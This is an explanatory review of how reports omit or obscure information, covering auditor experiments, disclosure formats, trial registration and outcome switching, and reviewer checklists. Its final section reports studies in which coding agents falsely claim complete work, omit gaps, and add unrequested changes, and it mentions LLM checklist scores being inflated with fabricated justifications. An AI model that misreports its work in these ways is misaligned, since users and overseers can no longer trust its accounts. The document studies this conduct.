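Auditors who had received the reward recognized that the figures did not fit together, but their skepticism did not increase as the contradiction became more severe, and they were less willing to tell their manager about severe warning signs. Their questionnaire answers suggested that they saw the reward as luck that was unlikely to happen again, so they avoided the next risk.

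The experiment varied the severity of the warning signs, so it could show whether auditors' doubt rose where it was most justified. This is a better measure than a single rating of suspicion, and the reward made auditors do worse on it. But every case contained a warning sign, and the auditors decided only whether to investigate. The experiment therefore did not measure how many misstatements they would have found or how often they would have investigated a client with no warning signs.

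NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) summarizes two more experiments by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer. In the first, 36 professional auditors reacted to the reward as the earlier 112 had, but 52 accounting graduate students became more likely to follow up on warning signs. The students were not surprised by the reward. Brazel concludes that auditors learn on the job to expect no credit for skepticism, which is plausible, though students and working auditors also differ in other ways.

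In the last experiment, researchers told half of 71 accounting students that their supervisor consistently supported costly skepticism, which produced a larger increase in identifying and investigating warning signs. This is the most encouraging result in this research, but the students had not yet learned to expect a lack of support. Among the 112 working auditors, those whose own supervisors had rewarded them in the past were more motivated to be skeptical, but the single reward still had a discouraging effect.

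Consistency is hard to provide because teams change. According to research that Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer cite, people who were not on the client's audit the year before work about half of the hours. Auditors will often be working for someone whose habits they do not know, so one supportive supervisor cannot do much. In a survey of 127 supervisors, those who expected their own superiors to reward them for a subordinate's doubt gave higher ratings for costly skepticism, as did those with more experience of workplaces where people consult each other.

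Firms routinely teach skepticism with cases that contain a misstatement, so trainees learn that following up on a warning sign uncovers one, though at work it usually doesn't. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer recommend adding cases in which the investigation is justified but finds nothing, and using them to train supervisors as well as junior staff.

### Software that finds more warning signs

Auditors increasingly use software to search a company's records for unusual entries. In the guidance to the revised fraud standard, the IAASB says that automated tools may help auditors apply skepticism, for example by helping them analyze large data sets or challenge managers' claims, but do not replace the auditor's skepticism and judgment.

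Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer expect the incentive problem to matter more as audits rely more on data analysis and the search for outliers. An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose 20 of 1,000 accounts contain a material misstatement. Auditors working without software notice warning signs in 16 of those and in 98 of the sound ones, so 86% of their 114 investigations find nothing. A tool then flags 18 of the misstated accounts and 196 of the sound ones. Auditors catch two more misstatements but must carry out 100 more investigations, and 92% of the total find nothing.

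The firm may think that trade-off worthwhile. But if supervisors still judge each investigation by its result, auditors who follow up on every flag will look worse than they did before the firm bought the tool. They may start dismissing flags, including some of the 18 that matter. Careful documentation may not protect them, since the explanation in Sam's budget file did not improve his rating.

An account that the tool does not flag may be sound, or it may contain a kind of misstatement that the tool does not look for. To judge how much to rely on the absence of a flag, the auditor needs to know which records the tool searched, what it counts as unusual, and how often it has missed misstatements that someone found later.

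## Required disclosure and standard report formats

Readers of most reports have to find out how the writer chose what to show them. A required format settles this in advance, because a regulator, journal or customer fixes a list of items that everyone writing that kind of report must fill in. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) gives the example of American mortgages. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau merged two sets of disclosure rules into a standard loan estimate and a standard closing form, so borrowers now see the same items whichever lender they use.

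A format of this kind makes omissions easier for the reader to notice, because a missing answer leaves a blank. The reader also knows that the sender didn't choose the items, because someone else set them before anyone knew what a particular sender would have to report. The entrepreneur who showed three five-star reviews would have to enter her total number of reviews and their average score, so picking the best three would no longer help her.

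Readers can also compare reports. A blank is suspicious if 95 of 100 companies filled in that item, but it is probably harmless if only ten did.

If a form accepts "not tested" as an entry, however, a company that fears a bad result has a reason to skip the test. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, cite economic models that account for firms' reasons for gathering information, in which forcing firms to reveal what they know may leave the public worse informed. A form can avoid this problem by specifying which tests to run as well as which results to report.

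### Entries that are true but vague

A college that ranks tenth will probably call itself a "top 10 college", which is true but would also be true of the college that ranks first. Deversi and colleagues studied such vagueness with 158 people in Munich, who played a game with the numbers 0 to 5. People kept one role for 15 rounds and learned the true number after each. For 80 of them, the sender could report any range that contained the number, such as "2 to 5" for a 2. For the other 78, the sender had to give the exact number or stay silent. The experiment therefore tested a rule about how precise a report must be, while reporting itself stayed voluntary.

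The table shows what senders should do if half of the receivers are naive and assume the number is in the middle of any range they see:

| Sender's number | Message if ranges are allowed | Naive guess | Message if only exact numbers are allowed | Naive guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Silence | 2.5 | Silence | 2.5 |
| 1 | "1 to 5" | 3 | Silence | 2.5 |
| 2 | "2 to 5" | 3.5 | "2" | 2 |
| 3 | "3 to 5" | 4 | "3" | 3 |
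| 4 | "4 to 5" | 4.5 | "4" | 4 |
| 5 | "5" | 5 | "5" | 5 |

Careful receivers guess more accurately when senders can give ranges. They know that a sender who says "2 to 5" has a 2, since anyone with a higher number would have started the range higher, so they always guess correctly. When senders can give only exact numbers, a careful receiver guesses 0.5 after silence and is slightly wrong. Naive receivers do much worse with ranges. The average squared error across both kinds of receiver is 1.15 with ranges and 0.75 with exact numbers. Deversi and colleagues prove that, in this game, exact numbers give the smaller average error whatever the share of naive receivers.

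Most senders did what the theory predicts. They sent a message 75% of the time when they could use ranges and 51.5% when they had to be exact. Receivers most often guessed the bottom or the exact middle of the range.

Requiring senders to be exact helped naive receivers, the group it should have helped. Deversi and colleagues classed 43% of receivers as naive, and these receivers' guesses were about 0.25 points closer to the truth under the rule. Careful receivers' guesses were 0.14 points further off, and the gain across all receivers was only 0.06 points, but both differences could be due to chance.

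The overall gain became statistically significant only when the researchers dropped the 30% of rounds in which senders had not followed the theory, a test they added after seeing the data. They argue that a few odd decisions masked the effect. Senders hid a 5 in 12 of the 1,185 rounds, 11 of them under the precise rule, which led to very large errors. A company would probably not make that mistake. Still, the evidence that precision helps naive readers is stronger than the evidence that it helps readers on average.

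Stiftung Warentest, Germany's main product tester, gives each product a numerical mark and a label such as "very good", and companies may not advertise the label without the mark. Deversi and colleagues point out that a rule against vague reporting is easier to enforce than full disclosure, because anyone can see that an entry is vague, but a regulator may be unable to tell whether a silent company has the information. Vagueness is sometimes honest, though. If the person reporting a figure knows only that it is between 2 and 5, a form that requires one number will make readers too confident. A better form would have room for both a best estimate and a range, with a rule for calculating the range.

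### Entries that are exact but hard to read

A sender who must disclose exact information can still make it hard to read. The three researchers who ran the number game tested this in *Complex Disclosure*, with 294 people at a Harvard laboratory. The sender had a secret number between 1 and 10 and chose only how many numbers, from 1 to 20, the computer would add up to express it. A sender with a 2 could show a plain 2 or make the receiver add up 7, −3, 10, −8, 4 and −8. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess. People changed roles at random over 30 rounds and learned the secret number after each one.

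The unraveling argument applies here too, so only senders with a 1 should have a reason to send a long report. In the experiment, senders used reports of five numbers or fewer less than half the time. Most senders with a 1 or a 2 chose the maximum of 20 numbers, and most with a 9 or a 10 chose a single number.

Long reports helped senders with low numbers. Receivers guessed 1.18 points too high on average when the sender's number was 1, and 0.94 too high when it was 2. The average absolute error was 1.28 points for reports of 20 numbers and 0.24 for reports of a single number. Excluding rounds in which the receiver ran out of time reduced the error for 20-number reports only to 1.01.

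Receivers seemed aware of the tactic. At the end, Jin and colleagues asked them to estimate the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. Their average answer was 2.5, below the true 3.6, and only 12.6% of receivers answered too high. Yet during the game, the same people's guesses after such reports had averaged 4.2.

The researchers think overconfidence explains part of the rest. Of the people who also took a short addition test, 33.8% thought they had done better than they had. Someone who adds up 20 numbers in a hurry and gets 7 should suspect her arithmetic, because senders seldom hide a 7 in a long report. If she trusts her sum, she ignores the evidence from the report's length.

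Feedback nearly removed the error after silence in the original number game, but it was less effective here. Although receivers' errors shrank over time, they still guessed too high after long reports in the last ten rounds. Correcting for a long report may be harder to learn than correcting for a blank, because the receiver has to overrule an answer she has just worked out instead of guessing lower next time.

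The average annual report to the US securities regulator grew from about 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013. General Electric's report for 2014 had 103,484 words, which would take nearly seven hours to read at 250 words a minute. A long report isn't necessarily meant to obscure bad news, however. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* models managers who must release their news but can make it more complex, either to convey it more precisely or to make it harder to follow. Readers who treat every long report as bad news will therefore raise false alarms. A format could require a few plain figures at the front and leave the length of the rest to the writer.

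### Naming the outcome in advance

Medical researchers have used a required format to deal with a different kind of selection. A clinical trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. The researchers are supposed to choose one or two primary outcomes, by which they will judge the treatment. If they choose after seeing the data, they can pick the ones that make the treatment look best.

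Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly beneficial on any single outcome. If a trial measures 14 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one shows an apparent benefit is 1 − 0.975¹⁴, or about 30%. Real outcomes tend to be correlated, which lowers the figure, but it would still be well above 2.5%.

Registration removes this freedom if researchers follow the rules. They list their outcomes in a public database before the trial starts, so readers can check the article against the list. The largest such database is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine launched in 2000, according to *Update on the clinical trial landscape* (Gresham, Meinert and colleagues, 2022).

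In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered before publication, and 17 of them (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 of the later trials were registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) showed a significant benefit.

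Kaplan and Irvin considered several of the many other things that changed around 2000. The share of trials that used a placebo was about the same in both periods (60% and 64%), so the drop does not seem to come from later trials comparing new drugs with effective older ones, which makes a benefit harder to show. Industry involvement, present in 23 of the 25 later trials, and journals' preference for positive results cannot easily explain the drop either, because both should produce more positive results. Fewer promising new drugs were in development, but nearly all of these trials tested treatments that earlier studies had examined.

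Two rival explanations are harder to dismiss. First, ordinary heart care has improved, so a new treatment has less room to help. Second, outside researchers initiated most of the earlier trials, but the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later ones and may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain.

Later trials may also have shown a benefit less often because they used outcomes that are harder to improve. By a rough sorting of the outcomes Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials judged the treatment on measures such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Drugs can often improve such measures without preventing deaths or heart attacks. But the drop remains among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Of these, 7 of the 14 earlier trials showed a benefit, compared with 1 of the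 21 later ones.

The best evidence that registration mattered comes from outcomes that researchers had not named as primary. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If their researchers had been free to choose a primary outcome afterward, nearly half of the trials could have claimed a positive result, not far below the earlier 57%. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design cannot show cause. Registration and publication date coincide exactly in their sample, so the data cannot separate their effects.

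### Registered, then left out

Registration works only if someone compares the registered outcomes with the article, because readers can't tell from the article alone that an outcome is missing. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) at the University of Oxford made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of 2015. They looked for each outcome that the researchers had specified before the trial began, using the trial's protocol (its detailed plan) or, if they could not find one, its registry entry.

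They judged the articles by the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials (CONSORT), reporting guidelines that 585 journals endorse. CONSORT lets researchers change their outcomes after a trial starts if the article discloses and explains the change. The group therefore counted declared changes as correct reporting. Whenever it found an undeclared change, it sent the journal a letter for publication.

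| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes reported | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 0 of 20 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 55% | 23 of 58 |

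The articles also included 365 outcomes that the researchers had not specified in advance and did not declare as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

Journals with more publicly available protocols reported primary outcomes more faithfully. Protocols were available for 86% of the trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 54% in *JAMA*, 12.5% in *The Lancet* and none in the other two. A public protocol may discourage outcome switching, but five journals are too few to establish a pattern. Registry entries are also often less detailed than protocols, which may have made outcomes harder to match.

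Not every discrepancy is a distortion, and Goldacre and colleagues listed the differences in their letters without trying to judge which ones were distortions. Since 87% of the trials needed a letter, a reader learns very little from knowing that a particular trial received one. The finding that 19% of trials did not report a primary outcome anywhere is more informative. The group also cites an earlier review of 27 similar studies. In the studies that checked which way the changes went, switching favored statistically significant results in half of the trials.

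Some of the counts also depend on a disputed rule: the group treated a measurement at each point in time as a separate outcome. In one *BMJ* trial, repeated measurements of depression and anxiety produced 21 undeclared outcomes, and the trial's researchers objected that this exaggerated the problem. The rule matters because researchers who measure depression seven times can choose to emphasize the best month. But it makes averages such as 5.4 per trial higher than they would be if each thing measured were counted once.

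### How journals and researchers answered

Two journals rejected every letter. *The Lancet* printed most of them, after an average of 150 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* said they did not have space for every outcome, although both published articles that added unplanned outcomes. *JAMA* also described errors in registry entries as mainly a matter for the people who run the registries. Editors at *Annals* rightly argued that plans can be wrong, and wrote of specifying outcomes in advance that "it is not an altar at which to worship". However, CONSORT already allows researchers to change their plans if they say so.

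The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that interested readers could compare the article with the registration and protocol themselves. When Goldacre and colleagues did this, two people checked every trial and a senior academic then repeated the work, and they later learned of only two errors among 756 discrepancies. The comparison took them between one and seven hours per trial, and a doctor reading an article between appointments will not do it.

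Researchers replied to 20 of the 23 published letters. In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues report that nearly all of these replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. Some researchers thought it was enough to settle the outcomes before anyone analyzed the data, but by then they may have had reason to change them. Others referred to protocols that the public could not see. Some said that the changes did not matter because the main results were unaffected, or that they had not intended to manipulate anything. That may have been true, but readers cannot check it, and registration exists so that they do not have to take researchers' word for it. The Oxford group was an interested party, since it classified the replies to its own criticism, but it published the full correspondence so that others could judge.

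Journals might achieve more than the letters did by requiring a results table with one row for each registered outcome and a column for changes and the reasons for them. An omitted outcome would then appear as a blank in the article, so readers and editors would not need hours to find it. Neither *COMPare* paper tested such a table.

Registration also works only if researchers do it. Many major journals began requiring it in the early 2000s, but *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review that combined 19 studies of 5,144 trials, found that the share of published trials that had been registered rose from 25% in 2005 to only 52% in 2015. Every later trial in Kaplan and Irvin's sample was registered, but the institute that funded them adopted registration early and could insist on it. A missing registration from that period doesn't show that the researchers were hiding something,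 because many other trials weren't registered either.

### Matters that are not on the list

Senders can also infer from a list what they can safely neglect. Jin and colleagues cite evidence that when rules cover only a few aspects of quality, firms may move resources toward those aspects and do less about the others. Firms may also find ways to improve a required figure without improving what it is meant to measure. A similar problem arises when buyers compare products on one standard number. Some hotels charge a compulsory "resort fee" separately from the room rate, and some travel websites search by room rate alone. A hotel that moves $30 from its rate to its fee looks cheaper on those sites, although guests pay the same.

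Readers may make this worse if they assume that a completed form is a complete account. Form designers can reduce the problem by adding an open question for anything else a reader would want to know, and by revising the list when they discover what information senders have moved outside it. The next section covers reviewers' own checklists, which have some of the same problems.

Disclosure can also change how the sender behaves. A 2005 study by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, cited by Deversi and colleagues, found that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may give more biased advice because they feel freer to pursue their own interests. A form with a conflict-of-interest item therefore needs a second safeguard, such as advice from someone with no conflict.

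### Readers who skip the report

According to Jin and colleagues, two works from 2014, one by Ben-Shahar and Schneider and the other by Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, list many disclosures that people find hard to understand and argue that required disclosure has therefore failed as public policy. Later experiments on vague and complex messages suggest that senders cause part of this failure, because a rule that specifies only the content of a disclosure leaves them free to choose a confusing form.

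Inattention is another part of the failure. In field studies that Jin and colleagues review, people overlooked relevant details even when the information was available. Shoppers reacted much less to a tax when the price on the shelf excluded it, though they knew the tax rate. Customers of an online ticket seller bought more tickets, and more expensive ones, when the site didn't show its fees until the payment page.

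Summaries may help. Jin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein in which people often noticed information they had been overlooking only after they received it in summary form. Enke's results suggest why, since people with simpler numbers to process were better at remembering the missing ones. A drug fact box uses the same idea in a short table that lists the chance of each main benefit and side effect with the drug beside the chance without it. Patients can compare the columns without searching a leaflet, and an empty cell is easy to see.

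But a shorter table also has to leave more out, and a side effect without a row leaves no empty cell to show that it is missing. Researchers who test such a box should therefore check more than whether readers understand its figures. They could give some readers a box that lacks a row for a serious side effect and others a box that lacks an irrelevant row, then count how often each group asks for the missing information.

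## Checklists for people who review reports

A reader can ask for a missing fact only if she remembers that the report ought to contain it. A reviewer's checklist lists the items a good report includes, so she doesn't have to rely on memory. If "harms" is on her list, she will look for side effects in an article about a drug trial even if the article never mentions them.

A checklist does not show why an item is absent. If a report doesn't mention side effects, perhaps no patient had any, nobody recorded them, or the researchers left them out. Qureshi, Gough and Loudon (2022) edit trial protocols for the journal *Trials* using SPIRIT, a guideline that does for protocols what CONSORT does for trial results. Their pet peeves, listed in *The SPIRIT Checklist*, include items that researchers leave blank or mark "N/A" without giving a reason.

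### Sending reviewers a list

Medical journals have run most of the trials of reviewers' checklists. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (2007), Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues randomly assigned 129 manuscripts at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* to ordinary review alone or with a statistician, a checklist, or both. The checklist came with a standard letter that offered reviewers several reporting guidelines to choose from, and nobody asked whether they used one.

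The outcome was the quality of the final manuscript, not the number of omissions that reviewers found. Two raters who did not know which group each paper was in scored it before and after review on 36 items, for a total between 36 and 180. Among the 115 papers that completed the process, suggesting a checklist to reviewers raised the score by 0.9 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 2.1), and adding a statistician raised it by 5.5 (4.3 to 6.7).

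*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two larger trials with a more specific request. Reviewers in the reminder group got an extra email that briefly described ten important items that authors often report badly, and asked reviewers to check them and request whatever was missing. The researchers then measured how many of the ten items each published article reported adequately.

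| Trial | Published articles analyzed | Items reported, with reminder | Items reported, without | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles with trial results, seven journals | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Articles with trial protocols, *BMJ Open* | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

Each of the ten items is worth 10 points, so even the top of either interval is less than one extra item per article. The protocols adequately reported fewer than half of the items, so they had plenty of room to improve.

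These results don't show why the reminder failed. Reviewers may have missed the email, which came separately from the journal's usual instructions, or been too busy to act on it. They may also have asked for the missing items but not gotten them from the authors. To find out, Speich and colleagues collected reviewers' comments on some of the manuscripts, but had not yet analyzed them. They also cite a 2022 trial by Jones and colleagues, who gave reviewers each study's registered primary outcome. The published outcomes matched the registered ones no more often than before.

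### Making the list somebody's job

Checklists did better when someone was specifically assigned to go through them. In *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*, Cobo, Cortés and colleagues (2011) returned to *Medicina Clínica* to test an additional review based on guidelines such as CONSORT. This trial also measured the quality of the final manuscript. The European Association of Science Editors' summary, *Effect of using report guidelines during peer review on final manuscript quality* (2011), reported that the extra review produced a moderate improvement, but that authors had trouble meeting high methodological standards so late in their research. For example, a reviewer can get authors to describe how they assigned patients to treatments, but the authors can no longer change the assignment.

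*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled this journal's checklist results for 152 manuscripts and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations in final quality. The confidence interval runs from −0.22 to 0.61, so the data are compatible with slight harm or a sizable benefit. The average also combines results for a letter that reviewers could ignore with results for a separate review, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

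In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco and colleagues (2020) tested extra checking at *BMJ Open*. They randomized 24 manuscripts, and authors revised 18 of them. Speich and colleagues describe the improvement in this trial and the 2011 one as strong, and recommend that journals hire expert reviewers to check whether manuscripts follow reporting guidelines. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against reminders, because one trial was very small and the other took place at a single journal. Giving the list to authors instead is not an easy substitute. In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) report a trial that did not reliably show that the templates improved reporting.

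### Counting the omissions that reviewers find

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, measured detection directly. They took 119 manuscripts about randomized trials, as first submitted to 24 journals, and recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a trial. Each researcher completed an online training module and then had up to 30 minutes to check one manuscript with a structured tool.

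The tool covered eight CONSORT items and whether the authors had switched their primary outcome after registering it. It split each CONSORT item into specific points, and the reviewer had to answer yes or no to each. To check the primary outcome, she had to compare the manuscript with the trial's registry entry.

The comparison was with the reviews the journals had already received, about 2.5 per manuscript. An item counted as flagged if any of those reviewers had raised it. Pairs of experienced systematic reviewers decided which items were incompletely reported. In the table, false alarms are adequately reported items that reviewers flagged.

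| Item | Early-career: gaps caught | Early-career: false alarms | Ordinary: gaps caught | Ordinary: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 84% | 37% | 19% | 20% |
| Trial registration | 89% | 5% | 11% | 12% |
| Method of randomization | 76% | 15% | 34% | 24% |
| Flow of patients through the trial | 92% | 79% | 18% | 21% |
| Harms | 97% | 92% | 10% | 25% |
| Switched primary outcome | 61% | 23% | 11% | 2% |

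Ordinary reviewers flagged incomplete items no more often than complete ones. They classified an average of 5.03 of the nine items correctly per manuscript, but someone who never flagged anything would have got 5.46 right, because most items were complete. The comparison is partly unfair, since nobody had asked the reviewers to check these items and they also had to judge the rest of the paper.

The early-career reviewers classified 6.39 items correctly. Of the items they flagged, 59% were incomplete, compared with 39% of all items. So they were both more suspicious and better at telling gaps from non-gaps, though not on every item. They flagged nearly every manuscript on harms, whether or not the reporting was complete, but were almost always right on trial registration.

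This is partly because the tool and the experts used different thresholds. The tool counted an item as incomplete if a single point was missing, while the experts did so only if the gap would hinder combining the trial with others. Some of the false alarms were therefore real but minor gaps. But the early-career reviewers had also struggled with harms and patient flow in training, where they got 41% and 32% of the exercises right, compared with 100% for registration.

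This was not a randomized trial, and its design cannot separate the effects of the early-career reviewers' training, the tool, their single task and their knowledge that researchers were studying them. It also measured only detection. The reviewers caught 61% of switched outcomes, but the trial by Jones and colleagues suggests that this might have led to few corrections.

### Causes missing from the list

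Speich and colleagues and Chauvin and colleagues counted gaps only in the items on their lists. An experiment in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) shows what can happen to items that a list leaves out. It used a fault tree for a car that won't start. Engineers use these diagrams to set out everything that could make a system fail, grouped into branches.

*Facts vs. Fears* (1980), by the same researchers, gives the details. One group of college students saw six named branches, including the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Other groups saw only three of the named branches, plus "all other problems". Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The instructions stated that the named branches probably did not cover everything.

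Students who saw the full tree put 7.8 failures in 100 under "all other problems" and another 39 under the starting system, the ignition and mischief. One of the pruned trees left out those three branches, so students who saw it should have put about 46.8 under "all other problems". They put only about 16 there. Even that may exaggerate how much they noticed, because estimates had to add up to 100, and a student who forgot the missing causes entirely and scaled up the rest would have reached 12.8.

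A second study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought the car was less likely to fail at all. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. Expertise helped more in a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, where people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still did not adjust fully.

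It is less clear why people fail to account for causes missing from a fault tree. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may file them under one of the visible branches (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important ones (credibility). Trusting a published checklist would be reasonable, so that trust is hard to train away.

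The "all other problems" category resembles the "anything else missing?" item at the end of many checklists. In the car experiment, that category and an explicit warning together recovered only a small part of what the pruning had removed. Enke's one-line hint worked better, but his subjects knew exactly how many numbers were missing. The subjects in the car experiment were estimating percentages, so an open question might help more when a reviewer has to name a missing item. She could also write her own list before looking at the standard one, so that its categories do not steer her. This suggestion is a guess based on the car experiment, which did not test it.

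The way a list divides its items can also distort judgment. In *Fault Trees*, people thought a branch more important when they saw it split into two. A checklist with six questions about statistics and one about harms may lead reviewers to give statistics roughly six times as much weight.

### Checklists at machine-learning conferences

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper. Authors fill it in and reviewers see the answers, so it is both a required format and a reviewing aid. The 2024 version had 15 questions on topics such as limitations, error bars and the computing power used.

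The checklist instructions printed in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) show the current rules. The organizers reject papers without a checklist before review. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "NA" and justify each answer in a sentence or two, and reviewers take the answers into account. A "No" is generally not grounds for rejection, so authors risk less by admitting a gap.

The justification gives the reason something was left out, which a reviewer's own list does not. However, "NA" can mean either that the question does not apply or that the information is not available. Only the second may be an omission, and a reviewer who reads the answers alone cannot tell which is meant.

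Researchers have tried using language models to do the checking. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) reworded checklist questions for authors as questions for a reviewer, so that "Did you describe the limitations of your work?" became a question about whether the authors had done so. The model received one question at a time. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues offered a similar service to NeurIPS authors, who submitted 234 papers. For each question, GPT-4 received the paper, the answer and the justification, and returned comments and a score that only the authors saw.

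In over 70% of the 78 survey responses after use, users called the assistant useful. Among 52 respondents who described problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 of excessive strictness. These are volunteers' opinions, and the researchers do not claim that the assistant caused the revisions that followed. An author may have been satisfied with good advice on trivial points even though the assistant missed a serious gap.

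The more useful finding for reviewers, from Goldberg and colleagues, is that an author could cheat by having an AI rewrite the justifications, which raised the scores even when the new content was made up. The assistant gave more convincing justifications higher scores even though it had the full text of most papers to compare them with.

### Which checklists catch omissions

No trial here varied the features of a checklist one at a time, so we can only judge what works by comparing studies. The clearest difference is between checklists sent as advice and checklists that someone must complete. A letter and an email changed little, while a dedicated review improved manuscripts, and people using a tool that required an answer on every point found four times as many gaps as ordinary reviewers did. Those people had never reviewed a trial, so expertise seems to matter less for finding gaps than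 having that as the only task.

The wording of the items also matters. A beginner can answer "Is there a registration number?" from the article itself. But beginners who had to judge whether an article describes harms completely flagged almost everything. To catch a switched primary outcome, a reviewer also needs the trial's registry entry.

The car experiment gives little reason to expect a checklist to help people notice omissions that aren't on it. The same goes for auditors' lists of fraud signs and rubrics for judging AI answers. An editor who relied on Chauvin's early-career reviewers could send their registration queries straight to the authors, but should have an expert check the harms queries first. The editor should also still ask someone without the list to read the whole paper.

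## Report formats for AI systems and their developers

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and tests software, often for a long time with nobody watching. When it stops, it sends its user a short message about what it did. The user is in much the same position as the receiver in the number game, except that the agent can also make false statements. Unlike most readers of reports, she also has a log of every command the agent ran, kept by the software around it. Developers of AI systems also publish reports on their models, but outsiders usually don't have the underlying records.

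### What agents leave out

Coding agents' final messages are much shorter than the logs of their work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the two in 5,115 real coding sessions and found that the messages referred to 9.4% of the agents' actions on average. However, the median session had 59 actions, the median message made four claims, and the study matched each claim to at most one action, even a claim like "I updated all the tests" that stands for ten edits. Four claims could therefore cover at most 7% of 59 actions. The 9.4% figure mostly reflects how short the messages are, and can't show whether they left out anything important.

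*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from the same collection of sessions with the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Of 339 claims from cases in which an agent had admitted a problem after a user challenged it, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository, so the user still didn't have the change she had asked for. Clearing up a problem like this took an average of 4.3 more user messages.

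Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured omission more directly. They had agents running on 12 models review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as covered if the log showed that the agent had seen even one line unique to that file. By this lenient standard, 774 of 1,140 runs (68%) still missed at least one file. An AI judge then sorted the reports from those incomplete reviews:

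| What the agent reported | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A complete review, falsely | 409 | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| That it had not covered everything | 152 | 19.6% |

In these tasks, at most about 47% of the agent's claims of a complete review were true. Even if it had made that claim in all 366 runs that did cover every file, only 366 of 775 such claims would be true.

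Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that covered every file missed 32% of them, agents that didn't mention a gap missed 42%, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 77%, but their users knew to look further. The tasks were deliberately demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

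Other tests found much less overclaiming. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), 14 agent setups made 12 attempts each. Most never took a shortcut and still reported the job as done, and two did so twice. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, found 13 confirmed over-claims. In all 288 steps where the researcher could check, the agent had run the tests before its final message.

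The lowest figure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic monitored the model's internal use and found misleading accounts of how it had reached an answer in fewer than 0.01% of all monitored responses. That figure counts only cases at least as serious as an example Anthropic published. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, four in five incomplete reviews were misleading, but that rate covers only agents that had a gap to admit or hide.

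Agents also do more than users request. During training, Opus 5 often added fixes, tests and files that nobody had asked for. In every such episode that Anthropic reviewed in full, it disclosed the additions, though sometimes only partially.

### Careless and deliberate omissions

How suspicious a user should be of a gap depends on whether the agent left something out carelessly or deliberately. Most of these studies can't establish which happened. Smyth and colleagues compared agents' reports with their actions and drew no conclusions about intent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an agent that declared "All tests pass" after only searching the test files, and note that agents may well believe such claims. They also found that when an agent had departed from its plan, its message tended to resemble the plan more than the work. An agent that reused its plan as a summary would produce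 that pattern without meaning to hide anything.

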